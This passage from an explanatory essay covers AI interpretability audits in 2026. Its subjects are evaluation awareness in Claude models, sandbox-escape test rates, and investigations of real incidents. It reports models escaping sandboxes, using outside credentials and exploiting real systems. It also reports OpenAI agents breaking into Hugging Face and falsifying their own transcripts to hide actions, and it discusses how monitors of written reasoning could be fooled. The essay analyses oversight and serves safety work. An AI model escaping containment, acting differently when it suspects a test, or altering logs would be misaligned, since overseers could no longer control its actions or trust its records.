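With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, a rate of 26 per cent corresponds to a mention in about 0.6 per cent of explanations, or one in 170. The same model would have scored about 6 per cent with ten tokens per transcript and 70 per cent with 200. These figures are rough because mentions probably cluster, but they support the researchers' advice to use the measure for comparisons and not to treat 26 per cent as the strength of the model's belief. The method also misses cases, and on the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model showed in writing, because the 50 tokens seldom fell on the few sentences where the model expressed its suspicion.

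An explanation could mention a test even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested. The model might only recognise the format of a benchmark question, and some of the explanations named SWE-bench. The verbalizer, a capable language model, could also infer that there is a test from a description of the text. Either possibility would produce the first and third results in the table, since real conversations and rewritten prompts look less like benchmarks.

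Steering is a better check on the verbalizer because it changes the activations while keeping the prompts the same. The researchers computed the steering direction by comparing activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested with those on a matched prompt. The verbalizer clearly responds to that direction. Auditors need to know whether an unsteered model uses the same information when it decides how to behave, which this test does not show.

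The researchers prefer the explanations to asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, partly because a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached while answering.

### Newer models and routine checks

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios,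 compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

The new model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent could have occurred because the model respects limits or, at least partly, because it recognises when it is being tested on them. Opus 5.5 did about as well, at 3.3 per cent, and was less aware of being tested by Anthropic's own measure, which is some evidence that the drop reflects respect for limits.

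That measure now comes from a routine check of the model's internals, which cheema (2026) describes by quoting the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

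This is a more demanding standard than the one for Opus 4.6, which only required a mention. But a judge can't establish from a set of readings that awareness changed a choice. That takes an experiment. The main complaint from cheema is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic could estimate this by steering the model away from the "this is a test" direction and rerunning the sandbox scenarios. If the escape rate stayed near 3 per cent, the improvement would look genuine.

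Claude models do much of this work at Anthropic. In the study of Opus 4.6, Claude rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, and a separate Claude grader judged whether the rewrites succeeded. Using the same model family is probably an advantage here, because the prompts had to look real to a Claude model. A judge from another company might object to details that Opus 4.6 would not notice and miss ones that reveal the test to it. The awareness grader gains no such benefit from being a Claude model, and the safeguard is a comparison with human grading. That comparison shows that the grader applied the researchers' rule correctly, but it can't show that the rule identifies belief.

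Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing a network into understandable parts. The team now focuses on monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models' written reasoning, which developers have so far relied on, is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

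Autoencoders suit the second task better than the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think they need too much compute to run on every token while a commercial model trains, and suggest that SAEs or simple probes might need little enough. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns against rewarding a model during training for activations that look harmless when decoded, since this would teach the model to satisfy the decoder. Auditors could then no longer rely on the method in the cases where they need it most. An outside explainer would not protect against this, because the training would have changed the activations themselves. Rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks harmless carries the same risk.

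### Investigating the incidents of 2026

Lindsey's other reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved outside controlled tests, including by carrying out cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. The interpretability team has recently spent much of its effort on such cases. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists two of the resulting reports, one on the cybersecurity incidents and one, dated 9 October, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Lindsey also mentions an investigation of an incident during cyber testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

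The results of these audits affect the company that runs them. Nathan Calvin, in criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on the thezvi blog, says Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The developer's own tools can produce explanations of a model's motives that support either account, misconfiguration or misaligned goals, so the tools need checks that the developer doesn't control. The developer's interest in the result can bias these explanations whether or not Claude would protect another Claude model, and using a verbalizer from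 another model family would not remove that bias.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) compared the two main reports on the incident, one by METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and one by OpenAI. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found that they don't appear in OpenAI's 51-page report either. Judging by the reports, nobody examined the internals of the model involved.

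The agents had researched how to edit or delete the transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skilful falsifications that it had missed. OpenAI maintains that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the system relies on the same text the agents were trying to alter.

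Activations are harder for an agent to forge than a transcript. Investigators can recompute them by running a saved transcript through the model again, but only if they have access to the model. In the incident, METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. If an agent has altered the transcript, a rerun gives the activations for the altered text. To avoid this, developers would need to record activations as agents work or keep a log that the agents can't reach.

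Even with the activations, the tools might have worked poorly. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques do poorly on the behaviours that now matter, in which large models act as agents in complex settings over long chains of reasoning. Anthropic's most convincing explanations came from narrow questions, such as a single sum or the language of a reply. On the blackmail test, where the response was several thousand tokens long, the sampled explanations missed suspicions the model had written down.

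### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic released its training code and autoencoders for open models, which anyone can try on Neuronpedia. The released models made it much easier for Lek and colleagues, Denamganaï and Dingeto to study unsupported claims. These researchers tested the method but could not test the findings about Claude, because the weights of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and the verbalizers that read them are private.

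Outsiders could still repeat parts of the audit by using the released autoencoders to run all three evaluation-awareness tests on an open Gemma or Qwen model. They could use a grader from another company and prompts that vary the benchmark format and the likelihood of a test separately. These prompts would help to distinguish recognition of a format from awareness of being tested. The results would also show whether the pattern in the table is particular to Claude.

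Outside testing of closed models before release mostly concerns behaviour. Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but objects to the company's judgement about automated research. A model may recognise behavioural tests, which is the problem Anthropic's internal checks are meant to solve.

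Independent evaluators' access may improve under commitments made in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires, and can talk to the staff responsible. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government.

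Goodfire's part comes closest to an independent version of the Opus 4.6 audit. It will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and analyse the models' internals with its own platform, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. An outside team with this access could train a verbalizer on a copy of the subject model, which would keep the advantage in reading full activations. It could use warm-up summaries and graders from another company. It could also choose which transcripts and tokens to examine. So far the developer has made those choices, which affect what an audit can find at least as much as the explainer's model family does.

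Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. One of the four claims it will examine is that the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. That claim is harder to defend if written reasoning is becoming less informative. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

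The assessments will also have to keep up with new models. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI could release another model or two before Apollo finishes its four months.
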